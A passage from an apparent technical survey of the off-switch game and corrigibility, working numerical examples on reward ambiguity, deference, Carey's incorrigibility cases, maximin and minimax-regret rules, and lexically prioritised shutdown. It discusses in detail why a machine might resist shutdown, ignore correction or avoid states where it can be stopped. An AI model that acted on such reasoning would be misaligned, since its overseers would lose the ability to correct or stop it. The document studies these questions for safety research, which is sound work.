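| The machine's model of the person | Her decision if U = 10 | Her decision if U = −10 | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| She decides well in either case | Go ahead | Stop | 5 |
| She decides well if U = 10 and badly if U = −10 | Go ahead | Go ahead | 0 |

Acting and stopping are each worth 0 on average, and knowing U would be worth 5 in both cases. But the second row pairs a reward with its negation, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The person would make the same decision under either hypothesis, so the machine gains nothing by waiting for it.

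Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, build such twins into the game. They represent a person who errs as a rational player who wants to maximise −U. If she is rational with probability r whatever U is, deferring in this example is worth

½ × r × 10 − ½ × (1 − r) × 10 = 10r − 5.

If r is the chance that the person chooses correctly, deferring to them is worth 2.5 when r is 75%, nothing when r is 50%, and a negative amount below that. Benavoli and colleagues object that people don't try to minimise their own utility. That is a fair point about psychology, but when there are only two options, any mistake has the same effect as deliberately choosing the worse one.

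In these examples, the person's decision is uninformative given the machine's beliefs, though it may be informative in reality. Suppose the action is harmful and the person presses the switch to prevent it. A machine with no assumptions about her planner can explain this in two ways: the action is bad and she is deciding well, or it is good and she is deciding badly. If it considered these equally likely before the press, it still does. The machine learns something from the press only if it assumes that people use off switches well more often than not, which is a normative assumption.

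### Fully updated deference

That assumption leads back to Yudkowsky's objection, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out in detail. Suppose, for example, that a machine considers two utility functions equally likely. It achieves a utility of 100 if it pursues the right one, 0 if it pursues the wrong one, and 50 if it compromises, whichever is right. If people switch it off and pursue their own goals, they achieve 60 in either case. Of these options, the machine should prefer to let them switch it off.

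But the machine could also avoid shutdown, find out which utility function is right by studying people, and then pursue it. If this works, the result is worth 100, which gives the machine a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

Designers might try to prevent this by making sure that no observation could ever tell the machine which utility function is right. This is where permanent ambiguity might seem to help. Arbital's reply takes the form of a dilemma:

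- If people do better than the machine's compromise whichever utility function is right, they must act differently in the two cases. The machine can then learn which is right by watching them.
- If people would act the same way in both cases, the machine can't learn from them, but it also gains nothing by handing over control. Anything they could do that is fairly good under both utility functions, the machine could probably do better.

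In the example, no single outcome gives more than 50 under both utility functions, so people can reach 60 in both cases only by acting differently in each. The information that makes their control valuable also allows the machine to do without that control.

The original off-switch game avoids this problem because the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. It might also treat the person's decision as advice. In the middle row of the earlier table, with β = 1, a decision to stop lowers the mean of U from 1 to 0.41. That is still positive, so a machine that had kept control would go ahead despite her objection.

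### Three kinds of ambiguity

Ambiguity about the reward can affect deference in three ways, depending on whether the ambiguity matters to the decision and whether the person's choice would resolve it. The table assumes that two candidate reward functions are equally likely.

| Ambiguity | Example | Value of knowing the reward | Value of letting the person decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Choosing a road on an ordinary evening | 0 | 0 |
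| Relevant and resolvable | A toll to leave a jam, with a driver who decides well | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Relevant and unresolvable | A reward of 10 or its negated twin | 5 | 0 |

A machine has a reason to defer only while some ambiguity about the reward function is both relevant and resolvable, and deferring resolves that ambiguity. Once the machine has learned from everything a person might do, including her decisions about when to stop it, any remaining ambiguity is either irrelevant or unresolvable. The machine can therefore keep a very wide posterior over reward functions forever and never again have a reason to defer.

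*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal benefits from making human override less likely, because it sees override only as a threat to that goal. Clark calls a goal settled if the agent expects that an override would neither provide evidence about the goal nor correct the agent's mistakes in pursuing it. A machine with unresolvable uncertainty about the reward meets the first condition. If it also trusts its own competence, it has the same incentive to weaken human control as a machine that is certain of its goal.

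### When new situations renew the uncertainty

Deference could last if new uncertainty kept arising that the person could resolve. Suppose the value of an action is g + e, where g is the driver's lasting taste and e is something new each evening, such as whether she is late or has a headache. She knows e when she decides, but the car has only its distribution, which is normal with mean zero. After enough evenings the car has learned g, but its uncertainty about each new e is as large as before. If g = 1 and e has a standard deviation of 1, the incentive to let a rational driver decide stays at 0.083 every evening. This incentive comes from new information that only she has, not from reward functions that the data can't distinguish.

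Partial identifiability can also matter here because the data may not show whether she has such information. Our driver takes the motorway on 25% of evenings. If these are mistakes, letting her choose is worse than always taking the lane by an average of 0.27 per evening. But if her tastes shift randomly, as in the economists' model described earlier, she takes the motorway only when she really prefers it, and letting her choose is better by an average of 0.29. Both explanations fit the record at the junction equally well, so the ambiguity is permanent and whether the car should defer depends on its prior. It should let her choose if it considers shifting tastes at least 48% likely, and otherwise overrule her.

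People also often know facts about the world that a machine doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study cases where each side has information the other lacks. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and her AI assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The table gives the value of running it.

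| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to let the code run only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better, averaging (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. So even when the person is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her goals, it is sometimes best for the assistant to act without asking her.

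Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows, the machine can always defer without loss. The machine never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows, or if she can tell it everything she has observed. Lasting deference therefore requires her to have private knowledge that she can't fully pass on. Otherwise the car could ask whether she has a headache and then choose the road itself.

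Giving people better information doesn't always make an AI defer to them more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, Garber and colleagues compare a person who sees only the first digit of the version number with one who sees the whole number. With the less informed person, the best assistant always waits, for an average payoff of 1. With the better informed person, it runs one type of code without asking, for an average payoff of 4/3. Part of the reason is that waiting also lets her infer which code the assistant has.

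In a longer task, a machine can learn more, but it also loses more by shutting down. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a game of 100 rounds in which a machine can propose either of two actions. If the person responds to the first proposal by telling it to shut down, the machine learns that the proposed action is bad. But the other action might be good, and 99 rounds remain, so the machine stays on and does nothing instead of shutting down. Giving the person a third reply, "wait", solves the problem in this game, because a rational person would then choose shutdown only if neither action was worth taking.

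The post also points out that a robot would be useless if it asked before picking up every mug, so a machine that weighs the downsides of asking will sometimes act while still uncertain. Competition can give it another reason not to wait. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines whether AI systems still defer when several of them interact. If two competing systems each expect the other to act first, both may act without asking, even though each would have waited alone.

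### Is it bad for a machine to stop deferring?

In a reply to Yudkowsky quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Russell says that staying on to observe people is itself an action the machine can announce. If people might have a good reason to object, perhaps because the machine is blocking a railway line, it should announce its plan and wait. If observing is certain to be harmless, Russell sees no problem. This is a good answer while the machine is still learning from objections, but Yudkowsky is more concerned with what happens once it expects to learn nothing more from them.

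A defender of uncertainty could ask what is wrong with that. The machine resists shutdown because it calculates that people will be better off if it keeps running. If the calculation is right, switching the machine off would be a mistake. If it is wrong, the error must come from the machine's prior or its model of people, and such errors would cause trouble for almost any design.

Partial identifiability weakens this defence, because a machine can have a reasonable prior and a correct model of people and still be wrong about a particular person. Suppose continuing is worth 10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%, and no evidence can distinguish the two cases. The machine continues because the average is 2. This is the best choice given its information, but it does harm in 40% of such cases. The person affected may know that she is being harmed, but nothing she does would change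 the machine's estimate.

The defence also gives up much of what made deference attractive. Some researchers wanted deference as a safeguard in case the learning rule was wrong, and Christiano's easy goal inference problem suggests that nobody knows how to write a rule that reaches the right answer even with unlimited data. If a machine defers only until it has finished learning, it can learn the wrong goal from a wrong rule and then stop deferring when people still need to correct it.

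Russell argues that the result need not be perfect, because people would probably still be far better off with a machine whose final utility function gave them 99.9% of what was attainable than without its help. Yudkowsky expects that maximising the average utility function under any rule we now know how to write would destroy everything people care about, because that average would be so far from human values. The results on partial identifiability don't settle this disagreement. Most kinds of evidence identify an optimal policy in an unchanged environment, but in a changed one, how well the average reward serves people depends on the conditional prior.

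A more practical hope is that machines will take a very long time to learn everything they can, and that research on human decision-making will improve their models in the meantime. But a large number of possible goals doesn't guarantee lasting uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a program that assists people in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. If the answer to each yes-or-no question rules out half of the remaining goals, about 1,330 answers are enough to identify one goal among 10^400.

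### When the machine's model is wrong

In a story from Astral Codex Ten, an AI has concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. People tell the AI to let them shut it down, since otherwise it might choose the wrong colour. It asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and carries on with red paperclips. The uncertainty was relevant and people could resolve it, but every goal the AI considered possible was terrible. Russell blames this kind of outcome on a prior that ruled out the truth from the start.

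In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that a single programming error can have a similar effect. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, an error reverses the sign, so the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. It is still uncertain about θ, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says.

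If θ = 1, this lowers the result by 50. The combination occurs in 5% of cases, so it lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person can't achieve a positive average whatever orders she gives. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

Carey then considers a machine hard-coded to shut down when told to. The person can now get 1 in the 90% of cases without an error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid the states where she could stop it, it does, and the average becomes negative again.

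Milli and colleagues examine a milder error, in which the machine has the wrong list of features that people care about. If a feature is missing, the machine treats orders based on that feature as mistakes. For example, if three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), no weighting of the features makes the middle action the single best choice. A machine with this model would never follow an order to take that action, although the person might have a good reason that the model leaves out.

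In simulations, machines whose reward models lacked relevant features obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than a machine that always obeyed. Machines whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct set, and still eventually learned to perform as well as possible. This supports starting with a wide range of candidate rewards, because the extra uncertainty makes the machine more cautious at first and the person's orders can resolve it.

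Milli and colleagues also propose a test for whether the machine's model is missing features. A machine that uses whichever weights best explain the orders so far should follow almost any first order, because some set of weights will usually justify it. They have the machine obey the first ten orders and check how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If the share is well below 100%, the model is probably missing features, and the machine keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

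Carey describes an error this test would miss. Suppose a machine represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the person orders the good one, the order matches the machine's prediction. The machine passes the test, stops deferring, and repeats the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the machine permanently ignores orders to shut down.

Assuming that people have utility functions at all would be an even more basic error. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether she has one. If some of her values can't be measured on a common scale, every candidate function is wrong, and learning more about her will only help the machine choose among wrong candidates.

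*Human Control* (2023), which reviews this research, concludes that a machine of this kind may ignore instructions if the person is not rational enough or the machine's prior is inaccurate. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors, with code that people can check rigorously. The machine must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module.

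*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate objective that ranks above the machine's task, so no improvement in the task can justify disobeying a command to stop, even if the machine is certain about what people want. The paper also proves that deferring and being beneficial are logically independent, so a machine could accept every correction and still do more harm than good.

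## Caution, regret and incomplete preferences as other ways to handle the remainder

A machine that averages over the remaining candidate reward functions has no reason to defer when nobody can resolve the ambiguity. It might respond differently if it followed another decision rule.

### Four rules and one case

In the earlier case, an action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, stopping is worth 0, and no evidence can distinguish the two candidate reward functions. A machine that averages over them picks the policy with the highest expected value.

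The worst-case rule, also known as maximin, ignores the probabilities. It picks the policy whose lowest value across the candidates is as high as possible:

max over π of min over R of V(π, R).

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one for each candidate, and picks the policy that could fall short by the least:

min over π of max over R of [V*(R) − V(π, R)].

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe minimax regret as a game against an adversary who sees the policy and then chooses the reward that gives it the largest regret. If that regret is δ, no other policy would do better by more than δ, whichever candidate reward is right. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the same definition for candidates that may also differ in their transition probabilities and starting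 states.

Under the unanimity rule, a machine prefers one option to another only if every candidate does.

The table shows what each option achieves. The last row is for comparison, since it describes a person whose decision does carry information.

| Option | Value if the action is good | Value if it is bad | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 | −10 | 10 |
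| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Defer to someone who allows it half the time | 5 | −5 | 1 | −5 | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 5 | −5 | 1 | −5 | 5 |
| Defer to someone who is right 75% of the time | 7.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

A machine that averages over the possible reward functions acts, while one that follows the worst-case rule stops. It stops rather than defers because the person might allow a harmful action. It would stop even if she were right 75% of the time, although a machine that averages would then defer to her. If she never made a mistake, the worst-case rule would rank deferring and stopping equally. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that AI agents might not defer because they might not value learning, and the worst-case rule is one way this could happen.

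Minimax regret seems more favourable to deference, but the machine uses the person it defers to only as a source of randomness. Acting and stopping each have a largest regret of 10, and deferring to someone who allows the action half the time reduces it to 5. Flipping a coin would reduce it by the same amount. If she allowed the action 90% of the time, the largest regret from deferring would be 9, and the coin would be better.

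This preference for compromise is general. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) studies choices between an existing policy and a new one. When it is unclear which is better, minimax regret always assigns some people to each policy, unless fixed costs are large or there are moral objections to the split.

Requiring unanimity leaves the options unranked, because one candidate reward function puts acting above stopping, the other puts stopping above acting, and both put deferring to the uninformative person in between. The machine therefore needs another rule, such as keeping the status quo unless every candidate favours a change. Under that rule, a machine that starts switched off stays off, and one that is already carrying out the action continues. It defers only if the designer has defined the status quo as the person being in charge.

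### Which candidates count

The worst-case and regret rules would give the same answers if the odds were 99 to 1 instead of 6 to 4, because they do not use the weights that a conditional prior assigns to the members of an equivalence class. They still depend heavily on which candidates are in the set, and even a candidate with a probability of one in a million can determine the choice.

The worst-case rule also responds to differences that don't affect what anyone should do. On the evening when a wider motorway never jams, the motorway is worth 9 to both drivers, while the lane is worth 8.1 to the one who hates jams and 9.9 to the one who loves the view. The motorway has the better worst case. If the driver who hates jams also gets a reward of 2 for leaving the junction by either road, her choices stay the same, because this is potential shaping. But her values rise to 11 for the motorway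 and 10.1 for the lane, so the lane now has the better worst case, 9.9 against 9.

Regret doesn't have this problem, because adding 2 to both roads leaves the difference between them unchanged. Each road's largest regret is still 0.9. But regret does depend on the scale of each candidate, so the difficulty with an unknown β remains. Unanimity depends on neither the added constant nor the scale, because it uses only the order in which each candidate ranks the options.

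If the set includes a whole equivalence class, the worst-case rule fails because shaping can make every policy's value arbitrarily low. Minimax regret works in an unchanged environment, where a policy that is optimal for the whole class has no regret. Once the transition probabilities change, redistribution can make the affected actions arbitrarily good or bad, and every policy's largest regret can become infinite. Regan and Boutilier avoid this by assuming that the possible rewards lie within known bounds. Those bounds serve some of the same purpose as the prior in a machine that averages over rewards, and somebody has to choose them, just as somebody has to choose the prior.

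### Pessimistic agents that ask for help

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) use the posterior to decide which candidates the agent considers. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability, takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and then follows the worst-case rule within that group. If the favourable candidate has a probability of 60% and the unfavourable one 40%, an agent with a 50% threshold would consider only the favourable candidate and act, while an agent with a 95% threshold would consider both and stop.

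An agent like this avoids anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. At each step the agent draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posterior, and works out the value the mentor would achieve if both were correct. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. For a suitable set of models, they also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before unless the mentor causes it first. This protects against disasters that the designers couldn't describe in advance, but no real computer could run the agent in its general form. They also cite earlier experiments in which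 extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

The agent stops asking because it observes its rewards. The models it still considers plausible converge on correct predictions, including predictions of the rewards, so its worst-case estimate becomes accurate. Reward functions that the data can't distinguish never converge in this way.

Suppose the same agent can't observe its reward. The action is worth either 0.9 or 0.1, again at odds of 6 to 4, and stopping is worth 0.5. The mentor allows the action half the time, and only the current step matters. The agent's own worst-case value is 0.5. If the favourable candidate is drawn, the mentor's value is 0.7. With a margin drawn evenly between 0 and 2, one of Cohen and Hutter's suggestions, the agent keeps asking the mentor on 6% of steps forever.

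Here permanent ambiguity does produce permanent deference, because the agent judges itself by the worst case and the mentor by a random draw. The agent learns nothing from the mentor's decisions and would defer to a coin flip just as often.

### People without a single ranking

So far the candidates have been guesses about one hidden ranking. Benavoli and colleagues start with that case, then ask what changes if the person has no single ranking.

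Their machine learns a person's utilities from her choices, then proposes an alternative to the status quo. It can carry out the proposal, drop it or leave the decision to her. As in the original off-switch game, the machine gains nothing by deferring to a fallible person once it knows her utilities exactly.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and 30 noisy choices. A machine that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred. Machines that kept a posterior deferred in some runs, and the choice among three methods of computing the posterior made little difference. But observing more than 30 choices would remove much of the uncertainty, and with it the reason to defer.

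They then consider a person with two utilities and no fixed way of trading one off against the other. If she has to choose, she weighs them in roughly the same way each time, but not exactly. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the amounts by which option x beats option y on the two utilities. She chooses x with probability of about

Φ([tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|)),

where t is her average weight on the first utility, τ is the standard deviation of that weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

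Suppose t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, and one job is better than another by 10 for her career but worse by 9 for her family life. She picks it 60% of the time. She would always pick a job that was better by 0.5 in both respects, although its weighted lead would be the same. A machine that assumes she has a single utility function would treat her changes of mind about the first job as mistakes. If it were also sure of that function, it would never let her decide, even though she had made no mistake.

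Benavoli and colleagues think this flaw is common in the training of language models, because the people who compare answers usually have to pick one. They propose letting people say they can't choose, and having the machine learn several utilities. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that neither acting nor doing nothing is better than deferring under all her utilities.

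That result is weaker than it may appear, because if one person's two utilities for an action are 10 and −10, acting and doing nothing are also undominated. Benavoli and colleagues say that the machine remains undecided in such cases and takes no action. They also assume that the person keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better under all her utilities, so letting a rational person decide would have the same result as doing nothing.

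A second rule keeps every option that is best under at least one candidate utility. In the original example, this rule would exclude deferring to someone who allows the action half the time, since acting is best under one candidate utility and stopping is best under the other.

### Uncertainty from conflicting principles

Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that machines should not use a complete ranking of outcomes when they make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. The argument starts from theorems in ethics showing that principles that each seem compelling can conflict. For example, if one principle ranks population A above B, another ranks B above C, and a third ranks C above A, every complete ranking violates at least one of them.

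A machine could leave some of these comparisons open. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any cycle have to stay open, because ranking A above B and B above C already settles that A is above C.

The machine could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the three principles, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. For a cycle of n principles, at least one must be 1/n or more. This is another kind of floor on uncertainty. Better data about people would not lower it, and it would disappear only if people gave up one of the principles.

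Eckersley lists several things a machine could do when its ranking is incomplete, including nothing, choosing at random and asking for supervision, and says that none is ideal. If the machine has probabilities for which option is best, it could take the most likely one when it leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask. In the case with odds of 6 to 4, the lead is 0.2 and no evidence can change it. A machine with a margin of 0.3 would therefore ask every time, even if the person's answers gave it no information. With a margin of 0.1 it would never ask, even if the bad outcome were worth −1,000, because the rule doesn't depend on how much is at stake.

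Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others. A second conjecture is that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of those objectives. Neither conjecture has a proof. The second looks wrong for a machine that averages over its possible objectives, because such a machine behaves like one with a certain objective when it has nothing left to learn. The exception is also broad, since a person who is about to switch a machine off threatens nearly every objective it might have.

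### Would an agent keep the rule?

A capable agent that examined its decision rule might replace it, but it would often have no reason to if it judged the change by its current rule. A machine that maximises its worst-case outcome would not switch to averaging, because it would then act and might lose 10. A machine that minimises its largest regret would not switch either, because that regret would rise from 5 to 10.

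The case for changing is strongest if the spread of candidates represents ignorance about which one is right, with a 0.6 probability that it is the favourable one. Suppose the machine faces the same decision for 1,000 people whose cases are independent. If it acts for all 1,000, about 600 gain 10 and 400 lose 10, for a total gain of about 2,000. If it always stops, the total gain is zero.

Another weakness of minimax regret is that an option the machine doesn't take can change its choice. Suppose the action is worth 9 if the first candidate is right and −10 if the second is, stopping is worth 0, and the machine can't randomise. The largest possible regret is 9 for stopping and 10 for acting, so the machine stops. Now add a gamble worth 30 if the first candidate is right and −40 if the second is. The largest regrets become 21 for acting, 30 for stopping and 40 for the gamble, so the machine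 acts. Someone who controlled its list of options could steer it this way.

A machine that departs from the status quo only when every candidate reward function favours the change can miss gains that all the candidates share. Suppose it receives two offers in turn. The first is worth 10 under candidate A and −8 under candidate B, and the second is worth −8 under A and 10 under B. The machine refuses each offer, though accepting both would be worth 2 under either candidate. By its own standard, it would therefore do better to plan for both offers at once.

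Planning ahead brings an agent closer to averaging the candidate reward functions. If it can randomise, any plan that no other plan beats under every candidate maximises some weighted average of the candidates. An agent that never picks a plan that another beats under every candidate therefore acts as if it had chosen weights. If it regards the candidates as guesses about the true reward function, its posterior already supplies the weights.

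This reasoning is much less convincing if the spread represents several values that a person really holds. *The Specification Trap*, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, defends the view that it does. If liberty and equality have no common measure, there is no correct weighting to discover, so 0.6 is not a probability and the average is not an estimate of what the person wants. Acting for 1,000 such people would serve one of each person's values at the expense of another, rather than helping 600 people and harming 400.

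The result about weighted averages doesn't settle who should choose the weights. A machine could rule out plans that are worse under all of a person's values and let her pick from the rest. There would be no hidden fact for her choice to reveal. The argument that an uninformative decision is worthless wouldn't apply, because it assumes that the machine is trying to find such a fact.

Plural values remove the reason to average, but they don't explain why the machine should let a human decide rather than flip a coin. *The Specification Trap* argues that a machine forced to act must use an implicit weighting, make an arbitrary choice or ask for human judgement each time, and that asking doesn't scale. A designer who wants the machine to ask must make human control valuable in itself, which is a normative assumption.

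The machine would also need to determine which kind of spread it has. Someone who picks the career job 60% of the time may have two conflicting values, or one value and unreliable judgement. Her saying she can't choose helps only if the machine can rely on what she says about herself. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a machine can hold ordinary probabilities about which set of utilities a person has. It could then average over its guesses about her and still leave her conflicts for her to settle. This seems the most sensible combination, but it requires separating the machine's ignorance from her conflicts, and her choices alone may not be enough to do that.

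### Deference without uncertainty

If designers have to add a reason to defer anyway, they can add it directly, though this is harder than it sounds. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems suggesting that agents that meet some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

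Benavoli and colleagues consider giving a machine a bonus for obeying a command to shut down or keep running. The bonus must depend on the command, because a fixed bonus for being off would lead the machine to switch itself off. It must also exceed anything the machine could gain by disobeying. A bonus of 100 outweighs one task worth 10, but not eleven of them. They therefore have the machine compare options by obedience first and consider the task only to break ties. They would build this priority in, because a machine that learned from choices with no record of the command would favour whichever was more common, shutting down or continuing.

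*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes another machine that puts deference above its task, with three priorities in between: keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth and limiting side effects. With odds of 6 to 4, a machine that puts deference first waits for the person regardless of what she knows. If she allows the action half the time, waiting gives an average result of 1, compared with 2 for acting at once. The paper also proves that if the machine learns these priorities with small errors and plans almost optimally, the probability that it violates them in a single decision remains small.

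Strict priorities work less well for vaguer instructions. Benavoli and colleagues note that a machine ranking "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. A shutdown command is clearer, and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.
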